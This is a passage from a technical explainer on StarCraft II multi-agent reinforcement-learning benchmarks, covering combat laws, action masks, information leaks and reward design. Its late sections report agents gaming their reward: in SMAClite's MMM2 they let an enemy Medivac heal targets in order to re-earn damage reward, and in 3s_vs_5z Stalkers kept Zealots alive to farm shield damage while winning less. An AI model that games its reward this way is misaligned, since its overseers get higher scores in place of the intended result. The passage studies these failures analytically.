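| 5 against 3 | 2 of the five | 3.4 of the five | 4 of the five |
| 5 against 5 | None | None | None |
| 5 against 6 | 1 of the six | 2.5 of the six | 3.3 of the six |
| 5 against 8 | 3 of the eight | 5.3 of the eight | 6.2 of the eight |

All marines shoot, so their fights are probably closer to the right-hand column than average. If both sides fight equally well, the larger side wins under every exponent.

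The side predicted to lose can still win by luck. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) adds chance to the equations. In this model, the weaker side can win only if it draws level at some point. From there each side wins about half the time, so the weaker side's chance of winning is about half its chance of drawing level. An occasional win against the odds is therefore weak evidence of skill.

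In mixed armies, the order in which units die also matters. For this reason, *Combat Models for RTS Games* (2016) adds a rule for choosing targets to the square law. In one of Helmke and colleagues' test battles, the Zerg won convincingly because an Archon, a powerful Protoss unit, stood at the front of its army and drew the first fire.

### Focus fire and overkill

Lanchester's equations also treat losses as gradual, so a side that takes half a Marine's worth of damage loses half a Marine's firepower. In StarCraft, a wounded Marine shoots at full strength until it dies, so a side gains an advantage by focusing its fire on one enemy at a time.

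*Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (Leroy, Pisane and Ernst, 2022) reports that a Marine has 45 hit points and loses 6 to each shot from another Marine, so the eighth hit kills it. Suppose two groups of five Marines stand within range and fire in simultaneous volleys. The agent's five all shoot at the same enemy, while the enemy's five spread their shots evenly. The agent's first volley leaves its target with 15 hit points and the second kills it, so one enemy dies every two volleys.

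| Volleys | Enemies firing | Enemy shots so far | Average damage to each of the agent's Marines so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 18 | 21.6 |
| 5 and 6 | 3 | 24 | 28.8 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 28 | 33.6 |
| 9 and 10 | 1 | 30 | 36 |

After ten volleys, all five enemies are dead and all five of the agent's Marines are alive, each with 9 hit points left. The square law predicts a draw for five against five. The enemy fired 30 shots, enough to kill three Marines, but spread them too thinly to kill any.

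The result depends on how the enemy spreads its fire. If each enemy keeps shooting at the Marine opposite it, the last two enemies to die have time to land eight hits each. Two of the agent's Marines therefore die in the eighth volley, the last enemy can kill a third, and the fight takes eleven volleys.

The agent's side can do better by avoiding overkill. Every second volley needs only three shots to kill its target, so the other two are wasted. If those two shooters aim at the next enemy instead, the side wins in eight volleys, using 40 shots instead of 50. Against enemies that each shoot at the Marine opposite, it then loses only one Marine, in the last volley.

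Overkill gets worse as armies grow. If 27 Marines all fire at one enemy, eight shots kill it and 19 are wasted. A large team has to divide its fire among several targets, and in SMAC each Marine chooses its target separately. This probably helps explain why 27 against 30 is so much harder to learn than ten against eleven, although under the square law, the smaller side needs almost the same advantage in both. In 2019, Samvelyan and colleagues listed ten against eleven among their easy scenarios and 27 against 30 among the hardest.

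A team can also influence which units the enemy attacks. Leroy and colleagues write that the built-in AI attacks the closest unit with the highest priority and stays on it until its priority drops or it is out of reach. A unit that stops attacking loses priority. A wounded Marine that stops shooting and steps back may therefore send the enemy's fire to a healthier teammate, which brings the fight closer to the even spread in the table, but the team loses the shots that the Marine would have fired.

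### Kiting

A ranged unit can hit a melee unit that is still approaching. Helmke and colleagues modeled this as one free round of damage at the start of the battle. In kiting, the ranged unit repeatedly backs away and turns to fire, gaining another free round each time. To do this, it needs a longer range than its enemy and enough speed to open a gap.

In SMAC's 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers have to kite five Zealots, and the unit figures that Leroy and colleagues give show why. A Stalker has 80 hit points and 80 shield points, and a Zealot has 100 and 50. Given the damage each does to shields and health, a Stalker needs 13 shots to kill a Zealot, and a Zealot needs 11 strikes to kill a Stalker. If both sides attacked equally often, the square law would put the Zealots' strength at $5^2/11 \approx 2.3$ and the Stalkers' at $3^2/13 \approx 0.7$. Good targeting alone is unlikely to overcome a disadvantage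 of more than three to one.

Kiting prevents most of the Zealots' attacks and gives the Stalkers' shields time to recover, but it is slow. Samvelyan and colleagues report that the Stalkers have to kite for at least 100 steps, so an agent has to retreat many times before it learns whether retreating was worthwhile.

### SMAC's fourteen scenarios

Samvelyan and colleagues describe three types of scenario. In symmetric scenarios, both armies have the same units. In asymmetric scenarios, the enemy has the same kinds of units but at least one more unit in total. Micro-trick scenarios require a particular technique. They do not label every scenario, so the table below applies their definitions. The last column gives the difficulty they assigned after their training runs.

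| Type | Scenario | Agents' units | Enemy units | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | The same | Easy |
| Symmetric | 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | The same | Easy |
| Symmetric | 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | The same | Easy |
| Symmetric | bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | The same | Hard |
| Asymmetric | 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | Hard |
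| Asymmetric | 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines | 11 Marines | Easy |
| Asymmetric | 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | Super hard |
| Asymmetric | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | Super hard |
| Asymmetric | MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | Super hard |
| Micro-trick | 2s_vs_1sc | 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler (a defensive building) | Easy |
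| Micro-trick | 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots | Hard |
| Micro-trick | 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks (Zerg units that shoot) | 8 Zealots | Super hard |
| Micro-trick | 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | Hard |
| Micro-trick | corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | Super hard |

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) observe in *SMACv2* that the asymmetric scenarios are often harder than the symmetric ones, as one would expect from the square law. Adding one Zealot to the enemy's side changes 3s5z from easy to super hard. But scenarios with equal armies can also be hard. On bane_vs_bane, agents that learned independently quickly found a winning strategy, while every other method struggled and gave very different results from run to run.

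The difficulty labels depend partly on who trained the agents. D4MARL's *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)*, an online guide to the maps, lists 3s5z and 10m_vs_11m as hard and bane_vs_bane as easy, the reverse of the original labels. The five hardest maps are the same in both lists.

Unit choice also affects learning in ways unrelated to the strength of the armies. Each enemy adds one possible attack order, so each Colossus in 2c_vs_64zg has 64 enemies to choose from, while a Stalker facing the Spine Crawler has one. Samvelyan and colleagues identify this large number of choices as the particular difficulty of the Colossus scenario.

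### Ground that divides the enemy

Terrain matters in SMAC mainly in two of the micro-trick scenarios, 2c_vs_64zg and corridor. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenges Plus* (2022), which presents a suite with more obstacles and detours, singles out both. In 2c_vs_64zg, the ground varies in height, and the Colossi can cross it more freely than the Zerglings. In corridor, the important feature is a narrow passage.

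On open ground, 24 Zerglings can surround six Zealots, and under the square law each Zealot must be worth $24^2/6^2 = 16$ Zerglings to match them. MacKay shows that an army which fights in $N$ equal parts, one after the other, has only $1/N$ of its undivided strength. If the Zerglings have to arrive in four groups of six, each Zealot therefore needs to be worth only four Zerglings. Walling off the passage has a similar effect, because most of the Zerglings are stuck behind their own front rank.

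Agents can also divide an enemy without using a wall. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenges Plus* describes corridor as a task of avoiding the enemies first and then eliminating them individually. A team that splits the Zerglings by luring some of them away would also benefit from MacKay's rule, so a win on corridor does not prove that the agents learned to hold a passage.

### Two-Bridge

Panda and colleagues give terrain a larger role in Two-Bridge. A vertical cliff divides the map into left and right halves, connected only by two bridges. Each half has three regions where units or the marker can appear. The agent always has five Marines, and the enemy has three, five or eight.

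The agent wins as soon as one of its Marines comes within five units of the unguarded marker or every enemy is dead. Either event ends the episode, so the agent can complete only one of the two objectives.

Panda and colleagues combine the three enemy numbers with three arrangements of the map, which gives nine configurations. In each arrangement, the map chooses regions at random under these rules:

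| Arrangement | Agent's Marines | Enemy group | Marker | Region layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives equally far | Any of 3 regions on the left | Either of the 2 regions on the right without the marker | Any of 3 regions on the right | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 |
| Enemy nearer | Any of 3 regions on the right | Either of the 2 other regions on the right | Any of 3 regions on the left | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 |
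| Marker nearer | Any of 3 regions on the right | Any of 3 regions on the left | Either of the 2 other regions on the right | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 |

Every configuration therefore has 18 region layouts. Units and the marker also appear at random points within their regions, so episodes with the same layout still differ slightly. The two objectives are equally far only on average, since either may be in the closer region in a particular episode.

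The random layouts stop an agent from winning every game with one memorised march. When both objectives are across the cliff, an agent that always walks to the same region on the far side will find the marker there in a third of the episodes. But when the marker is on the agent's own side and the enemy is on the other, a fixed tour of the three regions on the agent's side would always find the marker. If five minutes are enough for that tour, the agent can win this arrangement without looking at where anything is.

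### What the march adds

In SMAC, the enemy comes to the agents and the fight starts almost immediately. D4MARL lists limits of 70 steps for 5m_vs_6m, 250 for 3s_vs_5z and 400 for corridor. Two-Bridge allows 600 steps, or five minutes of game time. At the same rate, 5m_vs_6m lasts at most 35 seconds. Corridor's limit is closer to Two-Bridge's, but a Two-Bridge agent may have to spend much of its time walking before any fighting starts.

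An agent with five Marines against three can lose by marching badly, even if it aims perfectly once it arrives. If the five arrive together, the square law predicts a win with four survivors. If they arrive one at a time, their combined strength falls from $5^2 = 25$ to $5 \times 1^2 = 5$, less than the enemy's $3^2 = 9$, and the three win with two survivors. This is a realistic danger, because agents in a pilot study by Panda and colleagues mostly commanded one Marine at a time and switched to another only after losing it.

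The ground can also help a weaker side. An agent with five units facing eight enemies could provoke them, retreat over a bridge and shoot them as they cross. If the enemies arrived in four pairs, their strength would fall from 64 to 16, and the agent would win with three survivors. If they arrived in two groups of four, they would still beat the agent. No SMAC scenario with Marines on both sides offers this kind of choice about where to fight, although an agent would have to discover a long sequence of moves to benefit from it.

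Two-Bridge also makes the agent choose an objective before any fighting starts. Panda and colleagues vary the number of enemies to change the risk of combat, and the distances to change the effort each objective takes. An agent that weighed these might attack three nearby enemies and avoid eight. But the marker is unguarded and the enemy stays put, so walking to the marker carries little risk unless the route passes close to the enemy. An agent could sensibly ignore the number of enemies and always take the marker, so winning that way is poor evidence that it compared the two options.

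### What identical Marines leave out

With only Marines on the map, several skills have no use. There is no healer to protect. All Marines have the same range and speed, so one that tries to kite another gets shot while it retreats. A wall across a bridge would not work as it does in corridor, because Marines can shoot it from a distance.

Choosing targets is also simpler when every enemy is the same type. Leroy and colleagues report that in 3s5z, a Stalker's shot takes 17 hit points from another Stalker but only 12 from a Zealot. The type of target therefore matters there, even though the two armies are identical. An agent trained only on Two-Bridge cannot learn such differences. Panda and colleagues leave mixed armies to future work, while Ellis and colleagues make them central to SMACv2, which draws new teams at random for every episode.

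## What the agent sees and which orders it can give

The same fight can be easy or hard for an agent depending on the interface, the software that turns the game into numbers and the agent's choices into orders. If the interface lists the distance to every enemy, the agent does not have to find enemies in an image. The agent also does not have to learn the range of its weapons if the interface blocks attacks on enemies out of range.

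### Pictures, lists and a coarse map

SC2LE describes the game as stacks of grids called feature layers. Each layer holds one property of every point in view, such as the terrain height, the type of unit standing there, its hit points or its owner. One stack covers the screen, and another covers the overview map, or minimap, which is coarser and leaves out unit types and hit points. Vinyals and colleagues played the game from these layers and found that 64 by 64 cells were enough for a person to pick out and control individual Zerglings.

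Orders in SC2LE imitate mouse and keyboard input. There are about 300 action functions, and many need arguments, such as a point on the screen. Before an agent can move a group, it has to select it, for instance by drawing a rectangle around it. On a 64-by-64 screen, each of the rectangle's two opposite corners can lie in any of 4,096 cells, and the agent also chooses whether to add to its current selection. Rectangle selection alone has $2 \times 4{,}096^2 \approx 34$ million versions. Vinyals and colleagues put the total number of possible actions at roughly 100 million, depending on the resolution.

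A network with a separate output for each of these would be far too large, so Vinyals and colleagues had their agents choose the function and each argument independently. With one choice per corner, the rectangle needs only $4{,}096 + 4{,}096 + 2 = 8{,}194$ outputs. But the second corner cannot depend on the position of the first, so an agent that is about equally likely to select either of two groups of Marines may draw a rectangle that starts at one group and ends at the other.

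SMAC replaces the picture with a list of numbers and does not require the agent to use a mouse. Each unit receives the distance, relative position, health, shields and type of the other units within its sight range of nine. It also receives the last orders of the teammates it can see, and the height and walkability of eight points around it. The agent can then find the nearest or weakest enemy just by comparing a few numbers. Terrain is harder to read, because the eight points can show a nearby wall but not where a passage leads.

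A SMAC unit has between 7 and 70 possible orders, depending on the number of enemies. These include stop, move, attack and an idle order reserved for dead units.

The Two-Bridge interface now gives the agent much less data than an earlier design did. *Scaling Strategy, Not Compute* (Panda, Kale and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the paper, describes the earlier design. It had 17 screen layers and seven minimap layers, each 64 by 64 cells, plus 55 numbers that included the coordinates of every Marine and of the marker. That comes to more than 98,000 numbers per step. The current design has two layers of 32 by 32 cells and, with five enemies, 22 numbers for the units' health and whether they are alive. This makes 2,070 numbers per step, and none of them is an exact coordinate.

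| | SC2LE | SMAC | Two-Bridge, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Detailed screen and coarse minimap | List of units within sight | Coarse map, health and alive flags |
| Who gives orders | One player, who must select units first | Each unit for itself | One commander for all five Marines |
| Directions of movement | Any point on the screen or minimap | Four | Eight |
| What is easy | Comparing the agent with a human player | Choosing a target | Seeing the whole map at once |
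| What remains hard | Finding the right place to click | Acting without a view of the whole fight | Judging distances and finding a bridge |

### Counting the orders in Two-Bridge

A Marine in Two-Bridge can stand idle, move in one of eight compass directions, or attack one of the enemies. With five enemies, this makes $1 + 8 + 5 = 14$ orders, and hence the $14^5 = 537{,}824$ joint orders mentioned earlier. Both counts change with the number of enemies:

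| Enemies | Orders per Marine | Joint orders | Outputs if the network chooses separately for each Marine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 248,832 | 60 |
| 5 | 14 | 537,824 | 70 |
| 8 | 17 | 1,419,857 | 85 |

If an agent wins less often against eight enemies than against three, some of the drop may therefore come from the longer list of orders rather than the enemies' added firepower.

Choosing separately for each Marine keeps the network small, but it has the same drawback as choosing the corners of a rectangle separately. If the network gives every Marine an even chance of shooting at enemy one or enemy two, all five will shoot at the same enemy in only $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 1/16$ of the steps. The Marines focus fire reliably only if the network gives each of them a high probability of shooting at the same target.

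### How an action mask works

At most steps, many of these orders are impossible. An action mask removes them as follows:

1. The interface checks every order against the rules and writes down a yes or a no for each. In Two-Bridge with five enemies, this gives a list of 70 flags.
2. The network computes a score for every order, including the impossible ones.
3. The program lowers the scores of impossible orders until their probabilities are practically zero, and draws an order.
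4. After the episode, the learning algorithm adjusts the network using the same masked probabilities.

The last step affects what the agent learns. In Huang and Ontañón's example with four equally likely orders, suppose the agent picks the first and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update pushes the first score up by 0.75 and each of the others down by 0.25, before scaling by the learning rate. If the mask blocks the third order, the pushes are +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. Because the third score gets no push, the agent learns nothing from this update about whether that order was possible.

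A program could also draw orders from the masked probabilities and then update the network as if there were no mask. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which trains agents on a complete but very small strategy game, reports that this shortcut did clearly worse than proper masking on the full game. It also names masking as the most important addition in its experiments.

Huang and Ontañón measured how much masks help by training agents to harvest resources in the same small game. The agent chose among all the squares on the map, but usually only two held a unit that could take an order. A random choice was therefore valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 by 4 map and about 0.35% of the time on a 24 by 24 map. Agents with a mask earned the full 40 points on every map size. The researchers also tried penalizing impossible orders instead of blocking them. The best penalty worked on the smallest map, but no penalty setting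 produced an average above 1 point on the three larger maps.

Part of the reason is that agents without a mask can learn to avoid an order before they ever need it. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain how. Whenever an impossible order wastes a step, training lowers its score. Because the same network weights serve every situation, the score also falls in situations that the agent has not reached yet, including those where the order would be useful. For a simplified network, they prove that the order's probability in such a situation is at most

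$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of orders and $K$ is the total downward push that has carried over from other situations. With 14 orders, each starts at about 7%. Once $K$ reaches 3, the limit is below 0.4%.

Zabounidis and colleagues tested this on Craftax and MiniHack, two exploration games that sometimes require a rare action such as descending a staircase. In Two-Bridge, the same problem is most likely to arise with attacking. An agent has no enemies to attack during a long march, so without a mask it could learn that attack orders are useless well before it meets one.

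An agent trained with a mask often plays worse without it, so its score with the mask measures the agent and the mask together. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average score fell from 40 to about 34 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest. On the largest map, about 150 of the agents' 200 orders per game went to squares without a usable unit.

### When the mask does the agent's work

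How much a mask narrows an agent's choices depends on what it checks. In SC2LE, the mask limits which functions an agent can choose but not the arguments it gives them. It stops an agent from ordering a move with nothing selected, but the agent still has to work out where to click. In tests by Vinyals and colleagues, an agent that picked at random among the available actions averaged 1 point on both MoveToBeacon and DefeatRoaches, while their best trained agents averaged 26 and 101, respectively.

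SMAC's mask also limits attacks to enemies within the shooting range of six. Suppose a Marine's network gives "attack enemy three" a weight of 99 and "move east" a weight of 1 at every step, whatever it observes. While enemy three is out of range, the mask removes the attack and the Marine walks east. Once the enemy is within range, the Marine fires with a probability of 99%. In a replay, this would look like a sensible advance and a well-timed first shot, although the network's output did not depend on its observations.

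Ellis and colleagues trained policies on SMAC that received only the time step and the unit's number as inputs. The mask of available actions still applied, so the policies had slightly more information about the battle than those two inputs gave them.

When a StarCraft II unit is ordered to attack a target beyond its reach, the game automatically moves it into range first. Samvelyan and colleagues introduced the range limit partly to stop agents from using this on distant enemies. But the limit of six also applies to Zealots, which fight hand to hand, so an agent controlling a Zealot can order an attack from a distance of six and leave the approach to the game. SMACv2 instead uses each unit's real range, but Ellis and colleagues set a minimum of two because they found that real ranges made attacking too difficult for close-range units.

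In ordinary SMAC, the action mask reveals little that the agent could not work out from its observation. Any enemy within the shooting range of six is also within the sight range of nine, so the observation already includes its distance. A mask leaks information when the interface computes it from facts that the observation leaves out.

Ellis and colleagues built a version of SMACv2, the extended partial observability challenge, to test agents on hidden information. The first unit to see an enemy sees it normally from then on. For each of the other units, the game makes one random draw, which succeeds with probability $p$, and the unit can see that enemy later only if the draw succeeds. If it fails, the unit cannot see the enemy for the rest of the episode, even at close range, unless the first observer dies and the game draws again. Units see as usual when $p = 1$, but when $p = 0$ only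 one unit at a time sees each enemy, and the others have to infer what it knows from how it behaves.

If the hidden information matters, agents should do much worse with $p = 0$ than with $p = 1$. With the mask in place, there was little difference. Ellis and colleagues think the mask encouraged agents to put heavy weight on attack orders, since the program would never pick an unavailable one. An agent could also tell from the mask which enemies it could attack, so it had less need to see them.

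They then removed the mask, so that an impossible order wasted the step. They also changed the fight from five against five to six against five, because they believed that agents in an even fight were too busy with basic problems for the choice of target to matter much. In this version, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving several tasks with $p = 1$ but struggled to reach even modest win rates with $p = 0$, and raising $p$ to 0.5 hardly helped.

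The final gap reflects both changes, and each result averages only three seeds. Removing the mask also forces agents to learn their own range, which adds difficulty even when they can see everything. Still, the comparison is good evidence that a mask can make up for missing observations and can therefore cause a test of hidden information to fail.

### The leak in the Two-Bridge pilots

Panda and colleagues trained agents in three pilot studies before settling on the current interface. The first study used PPO and a related algorithm, A2C, for 2 million steps without a mask. The map had five Marines on each side and both objectives across the cliff.

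These agents commanded one Marine at a time, probably because of the reward and not the interface. The reward for approaching the marker depended on a single designated Marine, so moving the other four towards it earned nothing extra.

The agents also moved in fixed directions. PPO with only the 55 numbers sent its Marine to the upper right wherever the marker was. Those numbers included the marker's coordinates, but the agent had evidently not learned to use them. With feature layers as well, PPO swept right and then upwards. A2C with feature layers crossed the nearest bridge, walked to the right-hand edge of the map and stopped there. These agents reached the marker only when it happened to lie on their route.

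For the second pilot, Panda and colleagues switched to MaskPPO and trained for 5 million steps on each of the nine configurations. They also based the reward for approaching the marker on the average distance of all living Marines. The agents now moved as a group more often. Against three enemies, they attacked together and frequently won. Against five, they attacked, took some losses, and then retreated to the upper right along a fixed path. Against eight, they often split up and lost, or searched a small area and then stood still.

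The screen in StarCraft II does not follow the units, so an agent that never moves the camera may be looking at empty ground while its Marines fight elsewhere. In the third pilot, Panda and colleagues locked the camera to the centre of the group so that the agent did not have to learn where to look. But the agents now killed the enemies on the screen and then stood idle until time ran out, even when other enemies were alive outside the view. They apparently relied on the screen, although the minimap still showed those enemies.

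The second and third pilots together had 18 training runs, one for each configuration in each pilot. There were no repeats because each run took five to six days on a single graphics card. With one seed per configuration, some of these habits may have arisen by chance in a particular run.

Panda and colleagues later called the results of both pilots unreliable because of a leak. Each enemy had its own attack order, and the available orders revealed that enemies were present and where they were, so the agents could skip part of the search that the map was meant to require.

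It is unclear how the leak worked. According to the description of the pilots, the mask checked whether an enemy was alive, which does not reveal its position, and the 55 numbers already contained the enemies' coordinates. Attack orders may have worked at any distance. If so, "attack enemy three" would have sent a Marine over the correct bridge using the game's own path-finding. This would also help explain why the agents tended to fight rather than go to the marker, because no single order led to the marker in the same way.

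Readers can easily miss the correction. The first version of the paper, *Scaling Strategy, Not Compute* (March 2026), presents the second and third pilots as its main experiments and does not mention the leak. Its abstract says that agents learn coherent manoeuvring and engagement. The current version has a different title, moves the pilots to the appendices and reports new training runs. The combat wins in the March version should not count as evidence that agents can find and defeat an enemy on this map.

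The failures in the pilots are somewhat more reliable evidence than the wins. An agent that stood idle while enemies were still alive failed despite having more help than the researchers intended. But the leak may have caused the tendency to ignore the marker, if it made fighting the easier option.

### The range check that remains

The current interface still masks attack orders. A Marine may attack only enemies within a distance of six units, and the program checks this using exact positions that the agent does not receive. The network also takes the mask as an input, so it can learn from the mask directly.

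This seems to prevent the agent from using the mask to search for the enemy. At the start of a march, no enemy is within six units, so every attack flag is off and the mask does not show which way to go. The agent has to bring its Marines to the enemy with move orders. The mask does not check these against the terrain, so the agent can order Marines to walk into the cliff and cannot use the mask to find the bridges.

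The mask still adds information at close range because its flags switch on at an exact distance, while each cell of the coarse map covers an area. The flags also link each numbered enemy to particular Marines, which a map with two layers probably cannot do. If enemy three is within range of one Marine but not its neighbour, the agent can narrow down where that enemy stands. Because the fog of war is off, the flags only refine positions the agent can already see.

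The agent can also still rely on the mask to time its first shot. If it prefers attack orders at every step, it will fire as soon as the range check allows an attack. A win is therefore weak evidence that the agent can judge distance. This help has not been enough to make fighting easy, since combat wins in the current version are rare.

Researchers could measure the remaining effect in two stages. They could first keep the filter but stop feeding the flags to the network, which would show whether the agent uses them for information. They could then replace the filter with the agent's own predictions of which actions are possible. Zabounidis and colleagues did this in their games by training the network to make these predictions from its observations and using them instead of the true mask at test time. The average score fell only from 43.9 to 43.2. A Two-Bridge agent might lose more, since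 it would have to estimate a range of six units from a map of 32 by 32 cells.

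## How the agent is rewarded

In SMAC, the goal is to win as many fights as possible, but agents normally train on a reward that also gives points for damage and kills. Some agents have learned to collect more of this reward while winning less often.

### Why winning alone teaches little

SMAC also has a sparse option, which gives a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end. In 5m_vs_6m, the five Marines can take up to 350 actions in 70 steps, and the only feedback on them is this final number. An untrained team also loses almost every fight. If it kills five of the six enemies and then loses, it gets the same −1 as a team that never fired a shot, so the algorithm gets no information about how close the team came to winning.

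A sparse reward, given only for the result of the game, can be enough when the opponent is weak. Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, trained agents on complete games against the built-in AI. At a low difficulty level, the sparse reward worked about as well as a hand-designed one. At level 7, it worked relatively poorly, presumably because the agent rarely won by chance. More training does not always help. In the attacking scenarios of *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenges Plus*, agents get no direct reward for the sub-tasks that lead to victory, and recent algorithms still did badly after much longer training.

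Researchers add a shaped reward to give the agent credit for progress during the episode. In *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning*, Shao, Zhu and Zhao (2018) rewarded units for the damage they dealt and penalized them for the health their side lost, with a correction for the different sizes of the two armies. An agent may raise its shaped reward in ways that make it less likely to achieve the goal. When Pang and colleagues used the game's own score as the reward, their agent sometimes missed its best chance to attack the enemy base because it was raising the score instead.

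### When shaping is harmless

Suppose a designer pays a Marine one point for each step towards a marker and charges nothing for steps away from it. The Marine can then earn more by walking back and forth than by arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to avoid such mistakes. The designer chooses a potential, $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every situation. When the agent moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, it receives the extra reward

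$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an episode of $n$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent cannot change the starting situation. If the designer also sets the potential of every final situation to zero, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so the best one stays the best.

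Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary. Apart from rescaling the original reward, any change that violates the condition can make a worse policy score highest in some environment, so a designer who makes such a change needs to know more about the task. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping failures to rewards that violated the condition.

The Marine that walks back and forth would get no extra reward under this scheme, because it would lose on the way back what it gained on the way out. But the scheme guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, and a badly chosen potential can still make that policy very hard to find.

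### SMAC's reward

Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) describe SMAC's default reward in *SMAClite*, their paper on a rebuilt version of SMAC that runs without StarCraft II. The team receives one point for every point of enemy health or shields it removes, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. SMAC then multiplies the reward by 20 and divides it by the sum of all enemy health, shields and possible bonuses, so the nominal maximum is 20.

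In 5m_vs_6m, the six enemy Marines have 45 hit points each, so the unscaled total is $6\times45+6\times10+200=530$. Victory accounts for $200/530$ of this, or 7.5 of the 20 points. The same calculation for two other scenarios gives:

| Scenario | All damage | All kills | Victory | Return if the team dies with one enemy left unhurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 10.2 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 10.4 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 15.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 12.8 |
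| 27m_vs_30m | 14.6 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 17.2 |

The victory bonus is the same in every scenario, so it is a smaller share of the maximum reward when the enemy army is larger. In 27m_vs_30m, a team could average 17 out of 20 without ever winning, because in SMAC a losing team keeps its points for damage and kills. A strictly potential-based reward would subtract those points at the end of the episode, leaving only the victory bonus.

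The default reward also does not penalize agents for their own losses. They still have a reason to stay alive, since dead units deal no damage, but that reason weakens towards the end of a fight. Michalski and colleagues saw this in agents that had learned to kite Zealots in SMAClite's version of 3s_vs_5z. When only a few Zealots remained, the Stalkers became "lazy" and tended to stand and shoot. The researchers think this is probably because dying carries no penalty.

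### Enemies that heal

According to Michalski and colleagues, SMAC's code calculates damage by subtracting each enemy's new health from its old health. If an enemy Medivac restores 10 hit points, the agents therefore lose 10 points of reward before scaling. Michalski and colleagues believe that SMAC's designers did not intend this penalty. They suspect that it confuses agents in MMM2, where both armies include a Medivac and where the best algorithms barely reached a return of 17.5.

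But this penalty also makes the damage reward close to potential-based. Health that an enemy regains and loses again adds nothing to the total, so a team that kills every enemy finishes with exactly 20, however much they healed. The penalty may slow learning, but it cannot lower a winning team's return, so an average of 17.5 means that the agents lost some fights.

SMAClite removes the penalty and rewards all damage from attacks. Agents trained with MAPPO in its version of MMM2 reached an average return of 24.63, nearly a quarter above the nominal maximum. They first attacked the Marauders, which hit hardest, and left the enemy Medivac until last. They also stopped shooting at wounded enemies so that the Medivac could heal them and the agents could earn reward for removing the same health again. SMAClite's scripted units instead attack healers first.

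The difference between 17.5 and 24.63 does not measure the effect of the charge, because the engines also differ in other ways, such as SMAClite's lack of attack animations. But without healing, no team can earn more than 20, so the part of the return above 20 must come from damage to health that the enemy had regained.

Agents have exploited shields in SMAC itself. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a training run on 3s_vs_5z in which the Stalkers soon won almost every fight. Later, their return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. The Stalkers had apparently learned to keep Zealots alive and shoot their shields again whenever they recovered. Samvelyan recalls the same exploit in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which says a patch later removed it.

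These results do not fit the claim that SMAC subtracts reward when enemies heal. If SMAC subtracted every point that enemies recovered, a team that won almost every fight would have a return close to 20 and could not raise it by winning less. The version of SMAC used for the 2021 run therefore cannot have subtracted all regeneration. Michalski and colleagues also write that regeneration can push SMAC returns above 20, which would be impossible if all of it were subtracted. Different versions of the code may explain the contradiction. Whatever the cause, returns from two SMAC papers may not be comparable in scenarios where enemies can recover.

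The exploit in 3s_vs_5z also harmed performance more than the one in MMM2, because the Stalkers gave up games they had already learned to win. In MMM2, the agents did eventually kill the Medivac, so sparing it at first may have lost them few games.

### Two-Bridge's reward

Two-Bridge has no healing, so nobody can collect points for the same health twice. Its difficulties come from having two goals. After each step, all five Marines share the reward

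$$r_t = N_t + C_t + 0.05\,D_t - 0.05\,L_t + K_t + T_t$$

$D_t$ is the health the enemies lost during the step, $L_t$ is the health the agent's Marines lost, and $K_t$ is the number of enemies killed. $T_t$ is the final payment, which is zero until the episode ends. $N_t$ and $C_t$ are approach terms for the marker and the enemy group:

$$N_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(\lVert p_{i,t-1}-b\rVert-\lVert p_{i,t}-b\rVert\big)$$

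$$C_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(\lVert p_{i,t-1}-c_{t-1}\rVert-\lVert p_{i,t}-c_t\rVert\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of the agent's Marines still alive, $p_{i,t}$ is the position of Marine $i$, $b$ is the position of the marker, and $c_t$ is the centre of the living enemies. The whole group earns one point for each unit it walks closer to the marker and loses one for each unit it walks away. A single Marine that runs ahead earns only a fifth of a point per unit, although one Marine is enough to win.

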